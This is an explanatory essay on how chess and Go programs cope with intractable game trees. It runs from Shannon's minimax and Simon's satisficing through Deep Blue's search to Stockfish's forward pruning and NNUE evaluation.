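# Superhuman game-playing programs as bounded heuristic searchers

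## Why perfect play is out of reach, and what Herbert Simon made of it

Chess and Go are two-player games in which the players take turns, both see the whole board, and nothing is left to chance. The best programs now beat every human at both games, but none chooses its moves by working the game out to its end from the opening position, and no foreseeable computer could.

Herbert Simon was an American social scientist who shared the Turing Award, the main prize in computing, in 1975 and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. In the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Gobet traces most of Simon's work to the question of how people with limited powers of thought still make reasonable decisions. Chess was one of Simon's favourite settings for studying this question because a best decision exists and is exactly defined, but is almost always impossible to compute.

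### The game tree and minimax

In chess, each legal move from a position leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. This branching structure of positions and moves is the game tree. One move by one player is a ply. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) dates the formal study of game trees to work that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published in 1913.

Shannon (1950) explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that chess has no element of chance, hides nothing from either player and must end after a finite number of moves. Every position therefore falls into one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. A program could find the class by following every line of play to its end and then working backward.

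The backward step is called minimax. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and a positive score is good for White.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | +9, −7, +2 | −7 |
| C | 0, +4, −6 | −6 |

Black picks the lowest number in each row, so the three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6 to White. White then picks the highest of these and plays A. (The nine scores are invented; the last column and the choice match Shannon's own example.) Move B could lead to the highest score, +9, but only if Black blunders, and minimax scores each move by Black's best reply. The same method works for a deeper tree, alternating between minimums and maximums from the last ply back to the first.

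If the tree runs to the end of the game, the scores are win, draw and loss, and minimax gives perfect play. Shannon described a game between two players who could play this way. They sit down, draw for colours and look at the board, and then one of them resigns or they agree a draw.

### How large the trees are

Shannon estimated that a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, lines of play. He calculated that a machine checking a million lines a second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 10^106. A computer a trillion times faster would still need more than 10^94 years. Alpha-beta search, a standard refinement of minimax, skips branches that cannot affect the answer, but far too many remain to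 search.

*An estimation method for game complexity* (2019) treats 10^120 as a lower estimate of the number of possible chess games, and compares it with the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. That estimate covers games of ordinary length, but the rules also allow very long and silly ones. In *The longest possible chess game*, Labelle calculated that a game can last 8,848.5 moves, and put the number of possible games between 10^29,241 and 10^34,082.

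The number of chess positions is far smaller, because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. Shannon estimated it at roughly 10^43 by counting the ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares. Gourion (2021) points out in *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion* that this count omits positions after captures and promotions, and includes many that could never arise in a legal game. Tromp (2025) gives a better estimate in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*. Tromp built a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 positions that is certain to contain every legal one, drew two million at random, and worked out with other people's help which of them could occur in a real game. About 5.5 percent could, which gives the figure in the title.

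Perfect play at chess is out of reach whether one counts possible games or possible positions. A machine that stored the correct result for each position once, instead of working it out again on every path that leads there, would need a table of about 10^44 entries rather than 10^120. Even at a billion billion entries a second, filling that table would take more than 200 million times the present age of the universe.

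Perfect play is even further out of reach in Go. The board has 361 points, each of them empty, black or white, and about 1.2 percent of the resulting arrangements are legal, which leaves roughly 2 × 10^170 positions. The number of possible games is at least 10 raised to the power 10^48. Games far outnumber positions even on a two-by-two board, which has 57 legal positions and more than 386 billion possible games.

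Size is only part of the difficulty. In Nim, players take matches from piles of any size. A player can tell who should win by writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another. If every column holds an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can win. This rule makes it unnecessary to search the game tree. Shannon thought that chess, with its arbitrary and complicated rules, would probably never have such a rule. As of May 2026, nobody had computed how a perfectly played game of chess would go, which *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* likewise attributes more to the game's complexity than to its size.

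### Estimating instead of knowing

A program that cannot search to the end of the game can instead search a few plies ahead, estimate how good each resulting position is, and run minimax on the estimates as if they were the results of finished games. An evaluation function produces the estimates. Shannon's illustrative version gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracted half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is White's total minus Black's.

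If White has a rook where Black has a bishop and a pawn, White's material advantage is 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. White gains 0.5 if Black also has one more weak pawn, and loses 0.5 if White has 30 legal moves to Black's 35. The position then scores +1.0, a one-pawn advantage for White.

An exact evaluation function for chess would return only three values, for won, drawn and lost positions. Shannon's returns a range of values, and he acknowledged that its principles were generalisations from many games and that one could probably find a counterexample to any of them. It also fails badly in the middle of an exchange. When White has just taken Black's queen and Black is about to take White's, the formula wrongly scores White as winning by a queen. Shannon therefore wanted programs to apply it only in quiet positions, after following captures to their end.

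### Simon's two kinds of rationality

Simon's 1976 paper *From substantive to procedural rationality* draws a distinction that fits this situation closely. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is appropriate to achieving given goals under given conditions. The goal and the environment determine the right answer, regardless of how the agent thinks. Simon's example was finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements, which standard methods can do exactly. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation, so it depends on the process: what the agent can find out, how fast it can calculate, and where it chooses to look.

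The distinction hardly matters for the diet problem, because a practical procedure finds the best answer. It matters a great deal for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Checking every route would find the shortest, but the number of routes grows so fast with the number of cities that nobody can check them all for large problems. Simon concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to be a theory of efficient ways to find good solutions, since there is no point in prescribing the best solution if no practical procedure can find it.

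Simon turned next to chess, where substantive rationality had proved unachievable for both people and computers. He observed that chess books, apart from opening catalogues, are full of advice about procedure, such as which features to notice and which moves to consider. In *The game of chess*, Simon and Schaeffer (1992) argued that the only non-trivial theory of chess is a procedural one. The substantive theory is trivial to state, since it consists of searching the whole game tree and then applying minimax.

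Simon's best-known procedural idea is satisficing, which usually means accepting the first option that reaches a set level, called the aspiration level, instead of looking for the best. In the 1976 paper, Simon described two ways in which practical decision-makers depart from true optimisation, and he was inclined to call both satisficing. They can simplify the problem until they can compute an exact optimum, trusting that it will be a good choice in reality, or they can keep the realistic detail and settle for a satisfactory answer. Minimax over a shallow tree with estimated scores is an example of the first approach, because it finds the exact optimum of a simplified version of chess. For modern programs, it is an open question whether this should be called by the same name as stopping at the first good-enough move.

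### How human masters choose a move

Simon had evidence that people play this way. Much of it began with Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who studied chess players as they analysed a position to choose a move. Simon reported that expert players search the tree very selectively, seldom considering as many as 100 branches. Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, gave the same ceiling for analyses lasting up to fifteen minutes. They conceded that players may not mention everything they consider, but thought the true number could not be more than double. Chess programs of the day examined from about 50 to 800,000 positions.

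De Groot found no large differences between strong and weak players in how much or how deeply they searched, but he did find one in memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated his memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. With middlegame positions from real games, which held 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

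Chase and Simon argued that masters see familiar groups of four or five pieces as single units, which they called chunks, rather than simply having better memories. They also argued that recognising these chunks brings good moves to mind before any search begins. Weaker players, by contrast, spend much of their time analysing bad moves. Simon and his colleagues estimated that a master knows about 50,000 patterns, but the estimate rests on computer simulation and other psychologists have contested it.

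The 1973 study tested only three players, and part of its result did not hold up. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with random positions. The strongest group did better than the weakest in all of them except the 1973 study.

The size of the effect is easiest to give on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. It turns a difference in rating, d, into an expected score for the stronger player, counting a draw as half a point:

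expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 1/1.1, or about 91 percent, and a lead of 800 gives 99 percent. Ratings are calculated from results against other players, so they measure relative strength, not closeness to perfect play. Gobet and Simon found that players rated 400 points higher recalled about five more pieces from a real position, but only about one more from a random one. Even the small advantage on random positions favours the chunk theory, since a player who knows more patterns will occasionally find one there by chance. Sensitivity to real positions also seems to start early. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) reports new research in which even novices processed real positions differently from random ones.

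These experiments test recall, so they show that strong players know more patterns but not how much of their strength comes from that knowledge. Strong players also search few positions, and the two findings together make Simon's account hard to avoid. Someone who looks at 100 positions out of 10^44 and usually finds a good move must be relying mostly on something other than search.

### Two programs that searched selectively

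Simon also tried to build the process he described. He wrote a chess program with Allen Newell, who shared his Turing Award, and the programmer Cliff Shaw, and they described it in their 1958 paper *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*. The program generated moves that served recognised chess goals and analysed them one at a time. It satisficed in the narrow sense, playing the first move whose value reached a set level.

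Newell and Simon published a search tree from one of their programs in which Black first considers four moves and a "no move", a pass that reveals what White is threatening. A full-width search, which examines every legal move, would typically have started with about 30. But under a first-acceptable rule, the order of the moves matters a great deal, because the program never examines a brilliant move that comes after an adequate one. Gobet concludes that the program did not play to a high standard, and that its value lay in forcing Simon to state his ideas about goals, expectations and satisficing precisely enough for a machine to follow.

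Simon's later program, MATER, looked only for forced checkmates, and it did better at this narrower job. He developed it with his son Peter and George Baylor. Its most important rule was to explore first the moves that leave the opponent the fewest replies. This rule suits the task because only a tightly constrained opponent can be forced into mate, and it also keeps the search tree narrow. Newell and Simon describe a position from a game between Edward Lasker and Thomas in which the program found a mate eight moves (15 plies) deep after examining 52 branches. With 30 legal moves at every ply, a full-width search to that depth would have to examine about 10^22 lines.

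Forced mates are a favourable case for search because the opponent has few choices and the program can prove that a mate it has found works, without relying on a fallible evaluation function. In most chess positions, the opponent has more choices and the program can't prove which move is best, so it has to rely on such a function.

In his 1976 paper, Simon could still write that any good club player was far better than any existing program. His account of procedural rationality described people, who think slowly, one step at a time, and hold only a handful of chunks in mind. Machines have since overtaken every human player. According to Gobet, the first program to beat a reigning world champion in a match, in 1997, disappointed Simon because it relied essentially on brute force rather than the selective, rule-guided heuristic search he had championed. On that reading, the limits Simon described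 belong to human brains, and enough computing power removes them. The travelling-salesman argument suggests otherwise, because neither a supercomputer nor a grandmaster can search 10^120 lines of play. It remains to be settled whether Simon's limits also apply to machines that outplay everyone.

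## Deep Blue and the idea of brute-force search

Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Its method is usually called brute force, meaning it won by calculating far more than any opponent could. How well that name fits depends on which moves the machine examined and how it judged the positions where it stopped. Claude Shannon had described the main options for both in 1950.

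### Shannon's two strategies

Shannon used the name Type A for a program that examines every line of play to a fixed depth and then applies its evaluation function. He expected such a program to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means evaluating about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes at a million positions a second. The program would also stop at the fixed depth even if a king was in check.

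Shannon's alternative, Type B, follows forcing moves until the position settles down and examines only moves that look worth the effort. He proposed scoring each move for promise, with high scores for checks, captures and attacks, and raising the score required as the search went deeper. He recognized that this could rule out strong moves. A move that leaves a piece open to capture looks bad, but it is often very strong because the opponent can't safely take the piece.

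Most early programmers preferred Type B, which stayed more popular until the 1970s, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon* page. The danger Shannon had noticed in it came from forward pruning, which means dropping moves that have not been proved irrelevant. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, called forward pruning error-prone and dangerous, though attractive because it shrinks the tree so much. If a program drops the right move near the start of its search, it will not find that move again, however deeply it searches the rest.

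Full-width programs replaced most selective ones as computers got faster. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, tied for first place with Chaos, one of the few selective programs left. Belle won the playoff convincingly. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, considered this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. One playoff is weak evidence, but the history of Cray Blitz also supports the claim. Cray Blitz began as a selective program, but the time it saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk. It switched to full-width search when a faster computer became available, and won the 1983 championship.

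### Alpha-beta search

Faster computers were part of the reason, but full-width programs also relied on alpha-beta search, which finds the same move as minimax without looking at every position. The small tree from the previous section shows how.

| White's move | Replies examined, in order | What the program now knows | Replies skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +6 | A is worth exactly +1 | none |
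| B | +9, −7 | B is worth −7 at most | +2 |
| C | 0 | C is worth 0 at most | +4, −6 |

The program has to examine every reply to A, because Black will choose the one with the lowest score. That score is +1, so A guarantees White at least +1. When the program finds that Black can answer B with −7, it drops B, since the remaining reply cannot make B better for White. The first reply to C limits White to at most 0, so the program drops C as well. It plays A after examining six positions instead of nine.

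The same reasoning applies to Black. Marsland gives a three-ply tree in which Black has one move that holds White to 5. Black's other move allows White a reply worth 6, so Black will avoid it, and the program need not examine White's remaining reply to that move. The method is named after the two numbers it tracks. Alpha is the score White is already sure of, and beta is the score to which Black can already hold White.

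Alpha-beta search always returns the exact minimax value. It skips a position only when one of the players already has an option at least as good elsewhere, so nothing in the skipped part could change the result. It may not determine exactly how bad a rejected move is (C is really worth −6). A program that uses alpha-beta still counts as full-width because, unlike Shannon's Type B, it leaves out only what it has proved irrelevant to the result.

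The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it had tried −7 first among the replies to B, it would have needed only five positions. With b moves in every position and a depth of d plies, the smallest possible number of final positions is

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. Marsland credits the most elegant proof to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. For the small tree, this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For larger trees, the work falls from b^d to roughly b^(d/2). With 35 moves per position, Marsland's average for chess, a search of eight plies falls from about 2.25 trillion final positions to about 3 million. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35, and the program can search twice as deep for the same effort.

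If the program always looks at the worst moves first, it saves nothing. Real programs therefore use rules of thumb to guess which moves are best. Deep Blue's chips tried captures first, beginning with low-value pieces taking high-value ones. A bad guess about the order slows the search but can't change the answer.

### What an extra ply is worth

In early measurements, searching one ply deeper raised a program's rating by about 250 Elo points. In later measurements, it still helped programs above master level, but only by about 100 points. Against an otherwise identical opponent, a 250-point lead gives an expected score of 81 percent, and a 100-point lead gives 64 percent.

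Minimax does not guarantee that searching deeper will improve play. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) showed that for an infinite class of game trees, searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random. In *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, Nau (1983) tested the effect on two simple games. In both, the players take turns cutting a board into strips and keeping one strip, until a single square is left. The number on that square decides the winner. The evaluation function is the share of the remaining squares that favour the player who has just moved.

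The games differ only in how the board is filled. In the first, every square gets its number independently at random. In the second, each possible move carries a plus or a minus one, and the total along the path to a square decides its number, so positions that are close together in the tree tend to be similar. Nau simulated 3,200 games of each kind and measured how often the program preferred a winning move to a losing one. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results with five moves per position and seven plies left to play:

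| Search depth (plies) | Independent squares | Similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |

Minimax treats estimates as exact. When there are many moves and the errors in their estimates are independent, some move is likely to get a top score by mistake, and the search passes that score up the tree. Nau proved that, under certain conditions, all the available moves become increasingly likely to tie as the search gets deeper, which leaves the program choosing at random. At six plies the program was right every time in both games because it searched almost to the end of the game.

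Chess does not seem to have this problem. Zuckerman et al. note that in popular games such as chess and checkers, programs that searched deeper almost always played better. Nau suggested that this may be because one move usually changes a chess position only a little, as in the second game. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed another explanation, that some lines of chess end early and give the search a few certain results. On either account, deep search works in chess partly because of features of the game, and it still needs an evaluation function that is right often enough.

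### How Deep Blue searched

Deep Blue combined a 30-processor IBM computer with 480 specially designed chess chips. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, it averaged 126 million positions a second (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). In three minutes, it reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies.

At that speed, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, gave a figure of close to 40 billion per move in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). With 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 5 × 10^17 ways to play the next 12 plies, and 40 billion is less than one ten-millionth of that number. Alpha-beta search accounted for most of the reduction.

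Deep Blue's builders wanted full-width search to guard against simple errors. They wanted the rest of the search to be selective, because strong human players calculate some lines far more deeply than a uniform search could reach. Their earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who had clearly looked further ahead. For Deep Blue, they gave up about two plies of full-width depth to make room for selective search.

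One selective method was the singular extension. A move is singular when it is much better than every alternative, and so practically forced. Deep Blue tested for this with shallower searches of the other moves. Extending every forced line would have made the search too large, so the program gave each side credit for forcing or forced moves, counted in quarters of a ply. It searched further only when a side had built up more than two plies of credit. A credit of 2.5 extended the search by one ply, and 3.25 extended it by two. Deep Blue could therefore follow forcing lines to a depth of about 40 plies.

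The other main method was quiescence search, which deals with a problem Shannon had noticed, that a position is hard to judge in the middle of an exchange. When the normal search reaches its limit, the side to move can accept the evaluation or make a capture. After a capture, the opponent has the same choice, and this continues until one side accepts or the captures run out. Deep Blue's version also included some checks and escapes from check. Hsu cites an early experiment in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search usually multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while four more plies can multiply it by a thousand.

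Quiescence search doesn't remove the problem of stopping too soon. Marsland describes a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the loss by putting one pawn after another in the way. Even a program that searches eight plies might score the position as if Black had given up four pawns to save the queen, when Black will lose the queen as well. Programmers call this the horizon effect.

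| Part of Deep Blue's search | What it examined | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Main search, about 12 plies | Nearly all moves not proved irrelevant | Full-width |
| Extensions, up to about 40 plies | Lines with forcing moves | Selective |
| Quiescence search | Captures, some checks and escapes from check | Selective |

The main search was not purely brute-force. Under a rule called "no progress", the program dropped a line if an earlier move could have led to the same position, on the assumption that a good move is best played early. Campbell and colleagues say that this had little effect in most positions. Hsu also writes that the 1997 chips could prune irrelevant moves in the last few plies, whereas the joint paper describes a search without general forward pruning. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but both describe a machine that searched very widely near the start of the tree and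 more selectively further down.

### The knowledge on the chips

Deep Blue's evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features of a position, from a particular piece on a particular square to complex patterns around the king. Its builders created and tuned most of them by hand. For example, a rook normally gains value on a column with no pawns in its way. Deep Blue added about half that extra value when a pawn blocked the column but could capture an enemy pawn, since the column might soon open. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

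Deep Blue also drew on human play in the opening. Grandmasters prepared a book of about 4,000 positions, and the machine used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games to give bonuses to moves that strong players had chosen.

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. Hsu writes that Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses by the fourth game and that speed alone was apparently not enough. The builders judged the search acceptable and spent the vast majority of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function. They largely left the parallel search alone, even though raising its processor efficiency, which they estimated at only about 8 to 12 percent for the full system, was the obvious way to gain speed.

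Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5 to 2.5. The result can't show how much the new evaluation function contributed, because the team had also more than doubled the number of chips, and six games are a small sample.

### The Bitter Lesson

In the best-known interpretation of Deep Blue's victory, *The Bitter Lesson*, the leading reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use computation beat methods built on human knowledge in the long run. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, while knowledge has to be added by hand, and researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other. In chess, many researchers had tried to reduce the need for search by building human understanding into their programs, but massive, deep search beat this approach.

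The field's history gives this argument considerable support. In *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (1991), by Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, Hsu reported that several rounds of changes by strong players had not improved Deep Thought's evaluation function much and had sometimes made it worse. In the same panel, Jonathan Schaeffer, who built chess programs himself, predicted that conventional methods would be unable to beat the world champion in a match for a long time, but Deep Blue did so six years later.

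Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, so Deep Blue's 8,000 features do not refute his claim that such knowledge eventually stops helping and gets in the way. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, replied that "ultimately" is not much of a guide to what to build now. He described Deep Blue as a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge, and guessed that a program that taught itself chess would have lost badly to it in 1997. For that year, Nielsen's description fits the builders' own account better than Sutton's does. Sutton's case rests on later programs that learned their own evaluation functions.

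Sutton also does not claim that Deep Blue found the best move by solving chess. The program had to estimate the value of every position where its search stopped, except for finished games and endings in its database, mostly those with five or fewer pieces. Search replaced much of the human skill of choosing which moves to consider, but Deep Blue still had to judge the resulting positions. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) contrasts the machine's 200 million positions a second with Kasparov's two. Even with that advantage, Deep Blue was almost as far as Kasparov from searching all of Shannon's 10^120 lines of play.

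The full-width part of Deep Blue's search was a practical choice. The builders left out most forward pruning because they lacked good evidence that it was safe. By 2001, they thought adding it might have made the search significantly better. Later engines such as Stockfish rely heavily on forward pruning.

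## Stockfish: strength from skipping almost every move

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess program that volunteers have developed since 2008, starting from the older program Glaurung. Like Deep Blue, it runs an alpha-beta search and applies an evaluation function where the search stops, but it relies far more on forward pruning, which drops or shortens most of the lines it could examine. The pruning uses rules that the developers know are sometimes wrong. A comment in the 2025 version of Stockfish's search code describes one of these rules as "(almost) safely" removing a move.

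### What 20 plies would cost

Suppose every position has 35 legal moves and a program is to search 20 plies ahead. The effective branching factor is the number by which each extra ply multiplies the size of the search.

| Method | Effective branching factor | Positions for 20 plies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain minimax | 35 | 35^20, about 10^31 |
| Alpha-beta with the best possible move order | about 6 | 2 × 35^10 − 1, about 5.5 × 10^15 |
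| A search that only doubles with each ply | 2 | 2^20, about 10^6 |

At Deep Blue's average speed, the alpha-beta search would take more than a year for a single move, while the last search would take less than a hundredth of a second. Alpha-beta can't get below the figure in the second row on such a tree, so a program can reach the figure in the third row only by saving work in other ways.

### Savings that do not change the answer

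Some of those savings are as safe as alpha-beta itself, or nearly as safe. If Stockfish has already found a forced mate in five moves, it ignores any line in which the quickest possible mate would take longer. In endings with few pieces, it can look up the exact result in a database called a tablebase.

The most important of these savings comes from the transposition table, which stores positions the program has already searched. The moves 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and 1.Nf3 e5 2.e4 lead to the same arrangement of pieces, so the program can search it once and reuse the result. For each position, the table holds the score, the depth of the search behind it, and whether the score is exact or only a limit. The program generally reuses a score only if the earlier search went at least as deep as the new one would. Stockfish 15.1 lost about 48 Elo points in test games when its developers cut the table from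 64 megabytes to 1, according to their *Useful data* page.

Even this method has a small flaw, because the value of a position can depend on how the players reached it. The game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, or when a position occurs three times. Stockfish stops reusing stored scores in this way after 90 plies without a capture or pawn move, which its developers call a partial workaround.

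### Null-move pruning

The null move is a pass, which the rules of chess do not allow. Newell and Simon's program used it to reveal threats, whereas Stockfish uses it to decide whether to stop searching a position.

Null-move pruning uses beta, the score at which the opponent would avoid a position because they have a better option elsewhere. If the side to move seems to be above beta, the program lets it pass and searches the opponent's replies to a much smaller depth. With 12 plies left, the search after the pass covers at most 3. If the score is still at least beta, the program drops the position without searching any of that side's actual moves.

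The assumption is that a player's best move is always at least as good as passing. This is nearly always true in chess. It fails in zugzwang, where a player would be safe if allowed to pass but has only harmful moves. For example, two pawns may block each other while each king guards its own pawn and attacks the other. Whichever side is to move must step away with its king and lose its pawn. A program that tried a pass here would wrongly conclude that the side to move was safe.

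Zugzwang is most common when a player has only a king and pawns left, so Stockfish doesn't use the null move in those positions. Zugzwang can also occur with more pieces on the board, so when 16 or more plies of search remain, the program checks the null-move result with a second search that turns null-move pruning off for the first part of the tree. With fewer plies left, it skips this check, so zugzwang can still cause errors.

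### Late move reductions

Before searching a position, Stockfish sorts the moves by how promising they look. It tries the move stored in the transposition table first. It ranks quiet moves, which capture nothing, largely by how well similar moves have worked elsewhere in the search. In plain alpha-beta, this order affects only the search's speed, but late move reductions make the program search moves near the end of the list less deeply, so the order can also affect the result.

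The Chessprogramming wiki's *Late Move Reductions* page dates the method's popularity to 2005, when Glaurung and another program, Fruit, published working versions. It gives the formula that an engine called Ethereal uses for quiet moves:

reduction in plies = 0.78 + ln(plies left) × ln(move number) / 2.47

With 12 plies left, the program searches the fourth move about 2 plies less deeply and the thirtieth about 4. If each ply doubles the work, searching 4 fewer plies cuts it to a sixteenth. The savings compound because the program applies the rule again at later positions in the same line. Stockfish also uses logarithms, then adjusts the reduction for about ten other conditions, such as the move's past record and whether the best stored move is a capture.

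If the shortened search gives a move a score above alpha, the score the player is already sure of, Stockfish searches the move again at full depth or close to it. This re-search corrects the score of a move that looked better than it is. It doesn't help when a good move looks bad in the shortened search, because Stockfish only re-searches moves that score above alpha.

The moves that a selective search misses are typically quiet sacrifices. Suppose White ignores an attack on a rook and brings another piece towards Black's king, with a forced mate 10 plies away. A 7-ply search finds the loss of the rook but not the mate. Shannon had worried that selective programs would miss this kind of move.

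### Futility and move-count pruning

Futility pruning relies almost entirely on the evaluation function, whereas null-move pruning and late move reductions both involve some search. When a position's evaluation is above beta by a large enough margin, Stockfish stops searching the position. The margin starts at about 110 of the program's internal units per remaining ply, or about 660 with 6 plies left, and shrinks if the player's position has been improving. A companion rule skips a quiet move if the evaluation plus a margin is still below alpha.

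Both versions assume that the evaluation is roughly right and that a few more plies won't change it by more than the margin. They can fail when a player is far ahead in material but has a badly exposed king, because one quiet move by the opponent may threaten unstoppable mate. Stockfish doesn't use futility pruning when a player is in check, and otherwise uses it only near the end of the search. According to the developers' comments, these depth limits matter for finding mates.

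With move-count pruning, the program tries a certain number of moves and then skips all the remaining quiet ones. The limit is 3 + depth² if the player's evaluation has risen since that player's previous turn, and half that otherwise.

| Plies left | Limit if the evaluation has not risen | Limit if it has risen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 6 | 19 | 39 |
| 8 | 33 | 67 |

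The program may skip nearly all the quiet moves when one or two plies are left, but in a typical position it skips hardly any when eight are left. This relies on a good move having already appeared near the top of the list. It fails when the only good move is an odd-looking retreat or a slow king move, since such moves have seldom worked elsewhere and so come late in the order. No re-search corrects the mistake here, because the program has not looked at the move at all.

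### How Stockfish recovers from its errors

All four rules become less drastic, or stop applying, when more plies remain. Stockfish uses iterative deepening, searching first to depth 1, then to depth 2, and so on until its time runs out. It may therefore miss a sacrifice at depth 20 but search it deeply enough to find it at depth 25. Most pruning errors delay the discovery of a good move, and they do lasting harm only if Stockfish has to play before it reaches the necessary depth.

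Stockfish searches some lines more deeply than usual, using its own version of Deep Blue's singular extensions. When the transposition table holds a good move for a position, the program may set that move aside and search the others to about half the normal depth. If they all score well below the stored move, it searches the stored move 1 to 3 plies deeper than usual. If several moves seem good enough, it may stop searching the position or search the stored move less deeply.

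These repairs are incomplete, and forward pruning is still error-prone, as Marsland warned, but the extra search depth it allows now far outweighs the errors. According to notes in *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020), from Next Chess Move, a site that archives development versions of Stockfish, early futility pruning adds about 50 Elo points and the rules for skipping moves at shallow depth add about 200. A 200-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of 76 percent against an otherwise equal opponent. The two figures can't simply be added because the rules overlap.

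### How small the tree becomes

The developers calculate the effective branching factor from a single search of the starting position. In Stockfish's *Useful data*, they define it by the formula

positions searched = (branching factor)^depth

Stockfish 18 searched 782,174 positions to reach depth 20, which gives a branching factor of 1.97, and about 495 million to reach depth 50, which gives 1.49. The branching factor falls with depth and has fallen from version to version. Stockfish 10 needed about 338 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 49.

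One search from one position gives a noisy result. Version 17.1, for instance, searched fewer than half as many positions as version 18 to reach depth 20. But an independent test supports the same conclusion. Laskos's *Branching Factor of top engines* measured an older version of Stockfish on 30 middlegame positions and found a branching factor of about 1.53.

In Stockfish, however, depth 20 means the 20th round of iterative deepening. Reductions end many lines well before 20 plies, and extensions take others beyond it. Stockfish's search of a million positions is therefore much less thorough than a 10^31-position search that follows every line for 20 plies. Its results in games are the evidence that this search is good enough.

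Greater depth still makes the program stronger, but the gains shrink. When the developers played Stockfish against a copy that searched one ply less, depth 8 beat depth 7 by about 191 Elo points, and depth 18 beat depth 17 by about 52.

### NNUE, a neural network made for fast search

Until 2020, people wrote Stockfish's evaluation function by hand, as they had for Deep Blue. Version 12 introduced NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), a technique that Yu Nasu had devised for shogi, or Japanese chess. A neural network multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights and adds up the results, usually in several layers, to produce an output. NNUE's output estimates how good the position is.

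An ordinary network would be too slow to run at every position of an alpha-beta search. NNUE saves time because one move changes very little on the board. Its inputs are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a white knight stands on g1 while the king stands on a given square. The first layer keeps a running total, in which each true fact contributes its own list of weights. If the knight moves from g1 to f3, the program only has to calculate

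new total = old total − weights for knight on g1 + weights for knight on f3

A capture also subtracts the weights for the captured piece. When the program takes back a move during the search, it returns to the saved total. A king move needs more work, since many of the facts depend on where the king is. The later layers have to run in full each time, but they are tiny. In February 2026, the developers widened one of them from 16 units to 32.

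When the developers turned this shortcut off in a 2023 version, the program's speed fell by 46 percent, from about 1.29 million positions a second to 0.70 million, and it lost about 68 Elo points. Even with the shortcut, the network is slower than the hand-written evaluation it replaced. The last version with that evaluation searched 2.30 million positions a second on the same model of processor, though the tests were not identical.

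Stockfish became much stronger despite losing speed. In tournaments between versions, version 12 gained 174 to 217 Elo points over version 11, depending on the set of openings. Not all of that came from NNUE, because version 12 contained other improvements. But version 11 had gained only 24 to 32 points over version 10 in the same tournaments. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation altogether in version 16, released in 2023.

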